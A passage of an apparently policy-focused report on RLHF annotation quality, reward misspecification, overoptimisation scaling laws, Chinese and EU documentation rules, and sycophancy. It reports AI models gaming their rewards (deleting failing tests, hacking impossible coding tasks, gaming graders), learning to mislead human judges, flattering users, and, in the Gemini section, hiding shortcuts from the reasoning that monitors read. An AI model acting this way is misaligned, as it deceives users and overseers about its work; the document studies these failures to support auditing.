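Independence is a stronger assumption still. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two annotators' mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The agreement rate becomes:

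$$a = 1-2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

If two annotators agree 77% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, each is right about 87% of the time. Accuracy falls to 64% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 50%, no better than tossing a coin, if it is 0.54. In the deposit example, two annotators who know no housing law both believe the same confident but wrong sentence about a deadline. Their shared error counts as agreement, so the developer can't detect it from the agreement rate.

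The calculation doesn't work when there is no correct answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer advice to sue and 40% prefer advice to write to the landlord first. Two random annotators will agree 52% of the time, since $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Applying the formula to that rate gives each annotator a 60% chance of being "right", although nobody has made a mistake. If the developer dismisses the 40%, agreement rises to 100%, but the data no longer includes the minority's preference. OpenAI's practice of choosing InstructGPT annotators who agreed with its researchers could raise the agreement rate in the same way.

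A legal minimum for agreement would therefore reward developers for hiring like-minded people. Requiring developers to keep each annotator's choices under a pseudonym would be more useful. Suppose half the annotators favour suing over deposits, and half favour suing over repairs. The same people may favour both, which would divide the annotators into a combative camp and a cautious one, or the two preferences may be unrelated. The totals are the same either way. Halpern and colleagues explain that once annotators' identities are removed, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same totals.

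Their proposal works without annotators' identities. It trains several reward models and weights them so that, for any pair of answers, the models that score one answer higher have a combined weight matching the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that a small set of models is enough, with the number growing in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared mismatch that the developer will accept. They also prove that developers can drop extreme reward models with a limited loss of accuracy. But the method treats disagreement as information about preferences. If 30% of annotators choose an answer because they misread the question, the models that reproduce their mistake get 30% of the weight, and the mistake is too common for those models to be dropped as extreme.

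### When experts disagree

One possible solution for hard tasks is to hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, using chatbot answers about mental health. They wrote prompts that varied in how severe the user's condition was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them, for a total of 360 answers.

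Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer on eight factors, using a five-point scale with a written description for each score. The factors included the likelihood of harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the chatbot's limits. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and produced 8,640 ratings.

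Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

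$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, researchers should not draw conclusions from data that scores below 0.67. The psychiatrists scored 0.147 overall and −0.203 on boundaries, where they disagreed more than chance would predict.

Averaging two experts' ratings can produce a score that reflects neither expert's standard, as the ratings for boundaries show. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Expert A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2, for an average of 3. In interviews, C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

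The interviews revealed wider differences in approach. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. The experts disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

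A study of three raters in one field can show that trained experts sometimes disagree on principle, but not how often they do so elsewhere. The statistics may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF, because they count consistent strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who scored every answer one point lower than a colleague would still pick the same winner in every comparison. The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but inconsistently interprets high harm scores as signs of greater harm. The finding on boundaries is better supported because C's explanation fits the numbers.

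A developer could remove much of that disagreement by deciding whether answers must include an explicit reminder and putting the decision in the instructions. Agreement would rise, but the developer would have made the decision for the psychiatrists. A regulator could learn this only from the instructions, so it should ask for them alongside any agreement rate. It should also ask which model's answers the rate came from, because GPT-5's answers divided the psychiatrists on boundaries more than any other model's did.

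What counts as an error also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the roles of extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the developer's own judgement, C is wrong whenever the developer's policy requires no reminder. If their judgements are evidence, such as evidence about what helps patients, disagreement suggests that the answer is uncertain. If annotators have authority, perhaps as representatives of the public, the developer needs a reason to overrule any of them. A rule could require developers to state which role they intend annotators to have. Many developers don't report disagreement at all. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

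### Models that learn to convince their judges

Annotators' weaknesses add noise to the feedback, and training also rewards a model for exploiting them. If annotators can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, a model can earn a higher score by becoming more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared the verdicts with known answers. The tasks were answering questions about a text (QuALITY) and writing programs (APPS). After RLHF, the models were better at persuading people but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. Wen and colleagues called this effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended").

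Those numbers no longer look reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs, which they say made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a model to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Optimising for human approval does create an incentive to mislead, which they do not dispute, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to its size, and a regulator should not base a threshold on them.

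Other evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In its Marketplace tests, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (deceiving someone with statements that are literally true). These tests measured what the model wrote, not whether readers ended up believing something false. Models can also win undeserved approval through sycophancy.

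A persuasive model can also raise the agreement rate even as annotators make more errors. Suppose each annotator independently has a 50% chance of accepting a certain kind of wrong answer. Two annotators will then agree about such answers half the time. If training makes the answers so plausible that each annotator accepts 90% of them, agreement rises to 82%.

Despite the bugs, Wen and colleagues' design would make a reasonable audit test. An outside evaluator could collect legal questions with settled answers, ask the model those questions before and after preference fine-tuning, and have people judge the replies under the annotators' original time limit. If people accepted a larger share of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers, its mistakes would have become harder to spot. The evaluator would need only black-box access, but to both versions of the model. The test can't cover questions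 whose answers nobody knows.

### AI annotators and their shared errors

An AI judge doesn't get bored, and it can compare far more answers than a developer could afford to show to people. But its errors are not independent. If a developer asks the same model three times and it makes the same mistake each time, a majority vote corrects nothing. A judge that is right on 76% of comparisons stays at 76%, whereas a majority vote of three people with the same accuracy and independent errors would be right on 85%. If the judge gives the same answer 99% of the time when asked again, the developer could truthfully publish that figure, even though the judge is wrong on 24% of comparisons.

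Some of these faults are easy to detect. AI judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. An inspector can swap the order of two answers and count how often the verdict changes, without needing to know which answer is better. Errors that several models share are harder to find. A panel of different models can cancel out one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text, or on each other's outputs, may all judge answers as if the thirty-day deadline applied everywhere.

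Researchers are also trying to make AI judges harder to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when feedback comes from an AI, training models through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Debate can expose a bad argument, but the judge may still not recognise the better one.

Some feedback recorded as human may come from AI. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that people doing this kind of work increasingly used chatbots to do it for them. If two annotators paste the tenant's question into the same chatbot and submit its answer, the developer records two matching human judgements, although both came from the chatbot. A rule that requires developers to validate an AI judge against people should therefore also require them to explain how they know that those people worked unaided.

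### China's annotation standard

China has a national standard for this stage of training, GB/T 45674-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on November 1 that year. The requirements described here come from the final Chinese text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is of the April 2024 draft, which differs from the final text in several ways.

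The standard covers preference fine-tuning. It defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking different responses to the same prompt, and notes that reinforcement learning can use the bad examples to make similar responses less likely. It separates "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, from "safety" annotation, meant to make its responses safer.

Before they start work, annotators must take training and pass an exam on the relevant laws, annotation rules, tools, risk recognition and data security. The organiser of the work must keep records of the exam, retrain and re-examine annotators periodically or when the rules change significantly, and suspend or remove those who fail.

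The Chinese standard requires the organiser to divide annotation work among four roles. Executors label the data, reviewers check the labels, arbitrators make and record the final decision when annotators disagree, and supervisors carry out spot checks. The same person may not label and review the same task. The EU's documentation form includes a question for developers about annotation methods, but it does not specify who may check whose work.

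Written annotation rules must state the objectives, data format, methods and quality measures, with separate rules for functional and safety work. They must explain how to recognise bad labels and give examples. The organiser's platform must log activity in enough detail to trace how each piece of data was handled. For every correction, the organiser must record who made the original label, who changed it and when, and what each version contained.

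Checks on finished labels depend on the type of data. People who did not work on a batch must check a random sample of it, although software may screen the labels first. If a sample of functional data is inaccurate, annotators must redo the work. If the sample contains illegal or harmful information, the organiser must discard the whole batch. Each safety label requires approval from at least one reviewer, and the organiser must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail the check.

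The final version relaxed some of the draft's demands and added others:

| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final, in force since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety labels | At least 30% of fine-tuning annotation | At least 3% of annotation |
| Recommended number of safety labels per risk | None stated | At least 200 |
| Separation of roles | Nobody may hold two roles in one task | An executor may not also be the reviewer |
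| Labels the arbitrator rejects | Annotators redo them | The organiser discards them or has annotators redo them |
| Annotation platforms | Preferably Chinese-made | No such preference |

ChineseStandard.net's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, lists the document as a recommended national standard, as the "T" in its code indicates. Its "musts" are conditions for conforming to the standard, so ignoring them is not in itself an offence. The standard can still acquire practical force, because SAMR offers it as a reference for customers accepting annotated data and for third-party assessors. Several of its requirements also appear in the companion standard GB/T 45654-2025, which supports the official filing and registration of AI services.

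"Safety" here covers much more than preventing injury or crime. CSET notes that the draft's definition includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The final standard takes its list of risks from the companion standard, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. The list includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image", as well as discrimination, defamation and violations of privacy.

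The same controls that catch careless labels therefore also enforce political conformity. Suppose an executor prefers an accurate answer about a government failure to an evasive one. A reviewer can reject the label because the accurate answer harms the national image, and if annotators disagree, the arbitrator decides. The records would still be in order, and agreement could be excellent. The penalties also put conformity ahead of accuracy, since a factual error in functional data means redoing the work, while prohibited content means discarding the batch.

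The standard also leaves gaps unrelated to politics. It doesn't require organisers to publish anything, calculate an agreement rate or recruit annotators who resemble the public. Nor does it set a minimum time per label or address pay. It handles disagreement by having somebody settle it, which suits a question about housing law better than the psychiatrists' dispute. China has taken the subject to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sr-da-gai* (2025), on security requirements for annotation services, lists China's industry ministry and the phone maker Vivo as its source.

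### Records an inspector could check

The most transferable part of the Chinese standard is its final chapter, which tells an assessor how to check each requirement. For example, the assessor performs typical actions on the annotation platform and sees whether the log records them correctly. A regulator with different values could borrow such methods without borrowing the list of prohibited content. It would need some further records too:

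| Record | What an inspector could establish | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each comparison | Whether annotators could have read both answers | That they understood them |
| Repeated comparisons and questions with known answers | How consistent annotators were, and how often they erred on checkable questions | Accuracy on questions that nobody could check |
| Each annotator's choices, under a pseudonym | Whether disagreement was scattered or followed stable camps | Which camp the model should follow |
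| Recruitment, training and exam records | Who took part and what they had to know | That their views matched the public's |
| Every version of the instructions | Which disputes the developer settled in advance | That it settled them well |
| Arbitration decisions and discarded labels | Who overruled whom, and how often | That the overruled annotator was wrong |
| An AI judge's version, rubric and verdicts in both orders | Whether order affected its choices | That it was free of errors other models share |

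Developers or their contractors can also fabricate records. Interviews with annotators offer some protection, especially if the inspector chooses whom to interview. Re-judging a random sample of the original comparisons is a stronger check, provided the new judges don't see the first verdicts. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually estimate the error rate to within four percentage points. That sample would be little more than 1% of a dataset with as many comparisons as InstructGPT had prompts.

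For the tenant's chatbot, housing lawyers could establish how often annotators had preferred an answer that misstated the law. The lawyers might still disagree about whether a tenant with a good case should sue at once or write to the landlord first. The inspector could then report how the lawyers split and which side the developer's labels more often matched, but could not count labels that matched either side as errors.

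## Reward models that measure the wrong thing

Even if housing lawyers with unlimited time judged every comparison used to train a chatbot that advises tenants, and never misread an answer, training could still reward the wrong behaviour. The labels would record which answer a lawyer preferred on reading it, not which answer would help a tenant recover a deposit. Better annotators therefore remove only part of this reward misspecification.

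### How good labels produce a bad reward

Casper and colleagues observe that reward models learn to reflect human approval, which is not the same as human benefit. An annotator reads an answer and never finds out what happened to the person who followed it. The most forceful-sounding demand letter to a landlord may not be the one that gets the tenant's money back, and the annotators' comparisons don't show which one does. A developer could try to collect data on outcomes instead, but it would arrive months later, if at all, and the outcomes would depend on the landlord as much as on the advice.

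Comparisons don't record how much better the winner was, and training can also magnify the resulting errors. In the survey's example, option A is always worth 1 and option B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of their comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate gives A a reward about 0.41 points higher than B's. If the starting model offers A and B equally often and $\beta$, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the optimal model for that reward offers A about 98% of the time. Its reward score is higher than the starting model's, but the average value of its answers falls from 2.5 to 1.05. If B is instead always worth 10 and the annotator overlooks this in 60% of cases, the average falls from 5.5 to 1.15.

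Numerical scores would solve this problem, since an average of 4 is higher than 1. But Casper and colleagues report that people find scoring harder than comparing, calibrate their scores poorly, and give different scores depending on the order of the examples.

A single reward function also has to score answers for every user. Two tenants may type the same question, one with savings and time to go to court, the other afraid of eviction. The best advice for them differs, but the function $r_\phi(x,y)$ takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it gives an answer the same score for both tenants. If the lawyers disagree because they pictured different tenants, the usual way of fitting a reward model treats their disagreement as noise.

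A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. Suppose the accurate answers in the lawyers' comparisons usually cite a statute. Rewarding accuracy and rewarding statute numbers would then fit the data about equally well, and the second rule is easier to apply. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that many reward functions can fit the same feedback even when the data is unlimited. If the reward model has learned the second rule, a chatbot optimised against it will earn a higher score by adding a citation to every answer, even if it invents some of them.

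This problem is called reward hacking. The survey cites a proof that, under mild conditions, developers should expect it by default. It also cites experiments in which more capable agents hacked their rewards more often.

Fresh comparisons help because they cover the kinds of answers the model has begun to write. But if the reward model overrates citations, the language model will learn to include them in most answers, and annotators may have few answers without them to choose. Developers often test a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people whether they like the results. This test won't catch invented citations if people like them.

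### Where true quality peaks

Finding where overoptimisation begins would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons by always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, and set aside 10% for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

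They did this with reinforcement learning, mostly without the drift penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the language model. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

Let $K$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and let $d=\sqrt{K}$. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

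$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(g-h\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(g-h\log d)$$

$R$ is the improvement over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants $g$ and $h$, which the paper writes as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are fitted separately for each method. The constant $g$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and $h$ reflects how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that benefit. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

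Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$, that means $g-2hd=0$. For reinforcement learning, it means $g-h\log d-h=0$. Solving each equation gives:

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $g/2h$ | $e^{\,g/h-1}$ |
| Improvement at the peak | $g^2/4h$ | $h\,e^{\,g/h-1}$ |
| Distance at which all the improvement is gone | $g/h$ | $e^{\,g/h}$ |

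As an illustration, if $g=1$ and $h=0.25$ (not the paper's own estimates), best-of-$n$ reaches its peak improvement of one standard deviation at a divergence of 4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which means picking the best of about 147 answers. The improvement disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers, so few developers would go that far by accident.

A bad estimate matters more in reinforcement learning. With $g=1$, quality peaks at 7.4 nats if $h=0.5$ and at 20.1 nats if $h=0.4$. A developer that misjudged $h$ by a fifth could stop far too early or far too late, and couldn't detect the mistake from the proxy score because it would still be rising.

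Several of the paper's other results are relevant to what a regulator could require. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence. The drift penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

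These results are a reason not to set a legal cap on divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a single limit would be too strict for one method or too loose for the other. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially. A developer could more usefully report the reward score and an independent measure of quality at several points in training.

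Random errors in the reward are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so the developer gets less than it expected, but quality never declines. Because the measured curves do turn down, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or the model is exploiting the proxy in some other way.

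The experiment leaves out most of what goes wrong with real feedback. The gold model's ratings were consistent and unaffected by fatigue. No one acted on the answers it rated highest, so the results could not include harms such as a tenant losing a deposit after following bad advice. The curves therefore show the damage from imperfectly copying ratings that are treated as perfect.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fit DPO and similar methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

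Buying more comparisons helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the improvement, $\Delta$, that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the comparisons from 33,000 to 330,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%. With 33,000 comparisons, moving more than about 11 nats from the starting model cannot raise the limit further.

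Regulations should not specify the 11-nat figure, because the proof makes the simplifying assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent. But the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fit the experiments closely. A developer that discloses how many comparisons it collected, but not how far it moved the model, reveals little about overoptimisation.

### Reward hacking in recent models

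The curves come from learned rewards, but much of the recent evidence of reward hacking comes from coding and other agent tasks, where a program often computes the reward. A test suite is also misspecified if a model can pass it by deleting the tests that fail.

By May 2025, developers were testing for the problem before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking alongside its other safety tests. The problem has persisted in stronger models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and still did so 20% of the time when instructed not to.

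The same summary reports a much lower figure for misconduct involving information that a task had deliberately hidden, which turned up in about 0.2% of training episodes. The two figures are compatible because impossible tasks leave a model no honest way to succeed, and so bring out hacking that ordinary work might not. A performance standard that capped "the reward hacking rate" would also need to specify the tasks, or a developer could comply by choosing easier ones.

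Google has also reported that Gemini 4 Argon tried, in rare cases, to game its own grading during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Developers can miss serious misalignment even with full access to their models. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that no permitted solution exists. It also expects reward hacking in reinforcement learning to become harder to reduce as models advance. Anthropic's audits would have satisfied a law that required developers to run their own tests before release, but would still have missed how severe the misalignment was.

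### The penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run, separate from any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

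The measurements appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

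Anyone counting the words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 by the end. The number that went unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have caught 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so it would have recorded a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse.

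Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning from view. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them. Two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in other models, but its direction is expected, since the penalty measured talk of shortcuts and Google cared about the shortcuts themselves. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

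An outsider almost certainly could not have found the error without being told, because no user ever interacted with the affected model. Google's report includes independent outside testing for chemical and biological, cybersecurity and manipulation risks, but testing Gemini 4 Argon, however thoroughly, cannot reveal a mistake made while training a different model.

Suppose instead that the same accident had affected a released model. An outside evaluator with black-box access could measure how often the model took shortcuts by setting tasks that offer a tempting one and inspecting the solutions. To measure how often the model did not disclose them, the evaluator would need the full reasoning, because a summary prepared for users might leave out the relevant sentence.

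Even an evaluator who had the full reasoning and measured a silent share of 36.4% could not tell from the finished model that the share had once been 11.2%. That comparison requires copies of the model saved earlier in training, or samples of what it wrote then. The cause would be even harder to establish, because it lay in which text the penalty was computed on, and only the training code and its configuration record that.

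Some properties of a model's reasoning also go unnoticed until someone invents a test for them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not yet exist. Saved copies would let an auditor run such a test later.

A documentation duty could address this failure with little effort. For every reward and penalty, the developer would record which text it takes as input: the prompt, the reasoning, the final answer or the results of using tools. An auditor could compare the record with the training code. The developer would also have to check the model's solutions for shortcuts and measure how often they occur, because the model may not mention them in its reasoning. A duty to report training errors would add less, because it depends on the developer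 noticing them.

### What the EU requires developers to write down

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring developers to document the reward directly. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose AI models must keep, including the main design choices in training and what the model is "designed to optimise for".

The developer of the tenant's chatbot could say it is optimised for "accurate and helpful legal information", which is the goal, or for "the score of a model that predicts which of two replies a lawyer will prefer", which is the reward. Annex XI does not specify which the developer must give, and a regulator needs both to look for reward misspecification.

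The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* turns the Annex into boxes to fill in. The form recommends 400 words on all stages of training together, 200 on how and why the developer made its key design choices, and 300 on how it obtained, selected and annotated data.

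The form's sample answer on the training process gives the optimisation algorithm and loss function used in pretraining, and states that the model went through the data once. It covers preference training in one sentence, which says the developer post-trained the model "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align it with human values and make it more useful.

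That sentence would be equally true of RLHF and DPO, so a regulator could not tell from it whether a reward model ever existed. "Human values" is also the developer's aim, and the sample offers no evidence of success. An auditor investigating the failures described above would need much more, most of it already on the 2023 disclosure list:

| Evidence | What the auditor could learn from it | In the sample answer? |
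|---|---|---|
| Loss function for the preference stage | How the developer turned comparisons into a reward | No, only the one for pretraining |
| Treatment of disagreement | Whether minority judgements counted as noise | No |
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | How well the reward model predicts judgements it has not seen | No |
| Stress tests of the reward model | Whether length, confidence or invented citations raise the score | No |

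A reward model's held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the annotators are. If annotators are each right 87% of the time and their errors are random, even a perfect reward model will match only 87% of their labels. If they are right 76% of the time, it will match only 76%. An accuracy of 74% could therefore be mediocre in the first case and excellent in the second. An accuracy of 95% would be suspicious in either case, because it would suggest that test comparisons had leaked into the training data or that the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern that the reward model has learned.

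High accuracy is also a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up under optimisation, because optimisation moves the language model's answers away from those in the test set. Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same held-out loss to be equally robust, but found only weak evidence for this.

A better test uses the finished chatbot's own answers. Suppose the reward model scores each of them three points above the starting model's answer to the same question, which amounts to predicting that people will prefer the finished chatbot's answers about 95% of the time. If new annotators prefer them only 60% of the time, the reward model greatly overestimates how often people prefer them. With 400 comparisons, an auditor could estimate that 60% to within about five percentage points. The auditor could also repeat the test on copies of the model saved during training to find where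 quality stopped improving. For legal advice, the new annotators should be lawyers, or the test will reward the same persuasive mistakes that training did.

To run a stress test, the auditor could add an invented statute to a wrong answer and check whether the answer's score rises. The auditor would need access to the reward model or, after DPO, to the probabilities that the starting and finished models assign to both versions of the answer.

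The form's word limit leaves enough room for all four kinds of evidence. An imaginary entry for the tenant's chatbot might read: "We fitted a reward model to 33,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and treated disagreement as noise. It predicted 72% of held-out labels, against an estimated ceiling of 87%, but only 58% on housing law. Adding an invented statute raised the scores of a third of wrong answers. Lawyers' ratings stopped improving at 7 nats, and we stopped training at 9." This entry reveals two serious problems and leaves more than 300 words for everything else.

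A developer could write such an entry today, but the form does not require it. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Annex XI also requires descriptions of adversarial testing and of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, but it does not mention reward models.

Very few people can read the entry in any case. The form specifies who receives each item:

| Reader | Access to the entry on the training process |
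|---|---|
| AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models | On request |
| National authorities | Through a request from the AI Office |
| Companies building products on the model | None |
| The public, including independent researchers | None |

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time. Confidentiality and trade secret protections apply to anything the developer hands over. A housing charity that built an advice service on the model would receive some other items without having to ask, such as the model's intended uses and a general description of how the developer cleaned its data, but it would not learn what the developer had optimised the model for.

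These restrictions protect commercial secrets, so a developer that worries about rivals copying its reward model has less reason to be vague in this confidential document than on a public web page. The easiest improvement would be a better sample answer, since developers are likely to take it as a guide to how much detail is enough. The form could also include a box for the text that each reward and penalty is based on. It would still not have covered Google's faulty run, because the form documents models placed on the market and that run was not part of one.

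## Flattery and the gap between stated and actual behaviour

Suppose the tenant asks, "My landlord only had thirty days, so he's broken the law, hasn't he?" No such deadline applies where the tenant lives. A sycophantic chatbot agrees anyway, even if it would have answered correctly if the tenant had just asked what the deadline was. Sycophancy results partly from reward misspecification, but outsiders can detect it without seeing the reward, by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Some developers have also stated publicly that their models should not behave this way, so a regulator can compare the stated intention with how the chatbot behaves.

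### How training comes to reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first systematic study of the problem in chatbots that companies had released. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when users said they liked it, dropped correct answers when users objected, and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

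Those models are long out of date, but the study's analysis of preference data is still useful. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

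Optimisation can turn a modest bias into a large one. Suppose annotators choose an answer that agrees with the tenant over one that corrects the tenant 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model agrees with 20% of such tenants and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the optimal model agrees with 65% of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. With $\beta$ as the weight of the drift penalty, it is:

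$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree})-P_{\text{start}}(\text{agree})=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

$A$ is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is the answer's reward. The covariance and average are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, optimisation has few agreeing answers to reinforce. In the example above, a model that began by agreeing with 1% of tenants would end up agreeing with about 7%.

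An auditor can't predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy by counting which answers won. Suppose that for nine corrections in ten, annotators choose agreement over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they choose it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. Yet a reward model that fitted these choices perfectly would give corrections the higher average score, and light optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

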